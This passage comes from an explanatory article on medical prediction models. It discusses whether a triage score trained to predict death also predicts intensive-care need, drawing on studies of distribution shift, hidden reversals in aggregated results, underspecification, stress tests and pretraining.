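| Treatable cases are also fairly safe | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Frail patients are at the highest risk | 0.78 | 0.53 |

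The first lesson helps the model predict both outcomes, because people with sprained ankles rarely die or need intensive care. The later lessons only help it predict death. A developer who tracked only the AUROC for death would keep training until they reached the model in the last row, even though the model in the second row is far better at predicting intensive care.

Researchers still dispute whether such reversals are common in practice. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the straight lines are partly a product of the tests. Many standard data sets contain no shift that turns a useful shortcut into a harmful one, so they can't show the damage shortcuts cause.

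An average can also hide a reversal. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell normal from abnormal ones, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Across the models, accuracy on the four collections and accuracy on the fifth had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched the 71,433 X-rays for a subset in which the relation was reversed, and found one of 55,000, about three-quarters of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. The overall positive trend must therefore come from the remaining quarter.

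The researchers searched for the worst set, so the result doesn't mean that a hospital would meet such a group by chance. Randomly chosen sets kept the positive correlation. But the researchers checked the reversal on models they hadn't used in the search, and the set had some medical meaning because it included more patients with certain disorders of the lining of the lungs.

Other work identifies conditions that weaken or reverse the relation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a simple type of model, errors in the training labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. Hospital records commonly contain both. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) covers data pooled from several sources, where a model can learn to recognise the source instead of the condition. A model's accuracy on its worst-served group in training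 conditions did not predict its worst-group accuracy after the link between source and label changed, and the size of the change was a much better predictor.

In the study by Liu and colleagues, accuracy in the old setting explained 75% to 84% of the variation in accuracy in the new one when most of the loss came from a new mix of people, but only 4% to 51% when most of it came from a change in p(y | x). A change of target is a change in p(y | x), so the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found are weak grounds for expecting a model that predicts death well to predict intensive care well.

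### Models that tie on the training target

The wide spread at the new Camelyon17 hospital shows that models can perform equally well in training conditions but differ greatly elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. Which one it returns can depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the random numbers used to start training. The researchers found the problem in image recognition, language processing and predictions from health records.

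Suppose that frail patients and those with severe infections both have a 17.5% risk of death, and that nothing else in the example changes. One model ranks the frail patients first and another ranks those with infections first. Both models have an AUROC of 0.76 for death, but for intensive care the first has an AUROC of 0.53 and the second 0.70. No amount of data on deaths would show which model to prefer, because the two groups are equally likely to die.

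D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the training task itself conflicts with the intended use. If the frail patients have a higher risk of death, as in the original example, every model that predicts death well will rank them first and predict intensive care poorly. A developer who has several models that predict death equally well can choose the one that does better on the second outcome and lose nothing. But when the two tasks conflict, any improvement on one outcome worsens predictions of the other, so the hospital needs separate scores.

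To help distinguish the two explanations, a researcher could train the Boston forest 50 times with different random numbers and calculate its AUROC for death and for intensive care each time. If the AUROC for death stayed the same while the one for intensive care varied widely, the training data would not have determined how the forest ranked patients for intensive care. If both stayed the same, with a high AUROC for death and a low one for intensive care, a conflict between the targets would be more likely.

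D'Amour and colleagues recommend "stress tests", which check a model for a specific behaviour that ordinary testing misses. These tests may compare groups of patients, use data from a changed setting, or alter one feature of a record to see how the score changes. Testing a triage score on a second outcome extends the idea, and it takes little extra work when a hospital already records both outcomes.

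Good performance on one target is evidence of good performance on another only to the extent that the two risks rank people similarly, which the covariance formula measures. The rankings are often similar, as the sepsis model's result on SEP-1 suggests. But the AUROC on the first target can't show whether they are, and the available data may not show it either for groups whose outcomes nobody recorded.

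### Broad pretraining

The strongest evidence for optimism comes from models first trained on a very large and varied collection of data. According to *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, pretraining on data from across the web has greatly improved the classification of images from unfamiliar sources. It is less clear whether the special methods applied afterwards have also improved, or whether their better results come from better pretraining.

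The benefit of pretraining varies between datasets. Miller and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data. For photos of wild animals, pretrained models followed a different line from other models. For satellite photos they followed the same line, and for Camelyon17 pretraining did not make accuracy at the new hospital any more predictable. Wider training data also helped in experiments by Rockenschaub and colleagues, where models trained on three databases did about as well at a new hospital as the best model trained on one. Developers seldom know in advance which single source will be best, so pooling is the safer choice.

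ETHOS and MedJev extend this to new outcomes, but they calculate a new risk for each one. Their success shows that what a model has learned about patients can carry over to a new target, but it is not evidence that a score calculated for one outcome can predict another.

The ECG foundation models in the study by Schubert and colleagues had broad pretraining, yet their scores for revascularisation ranked untested patients' risk of cardiac events worse than chance. Pretraining had given the models a rich description of the ECG, but the final training still determined which patients received high scores.
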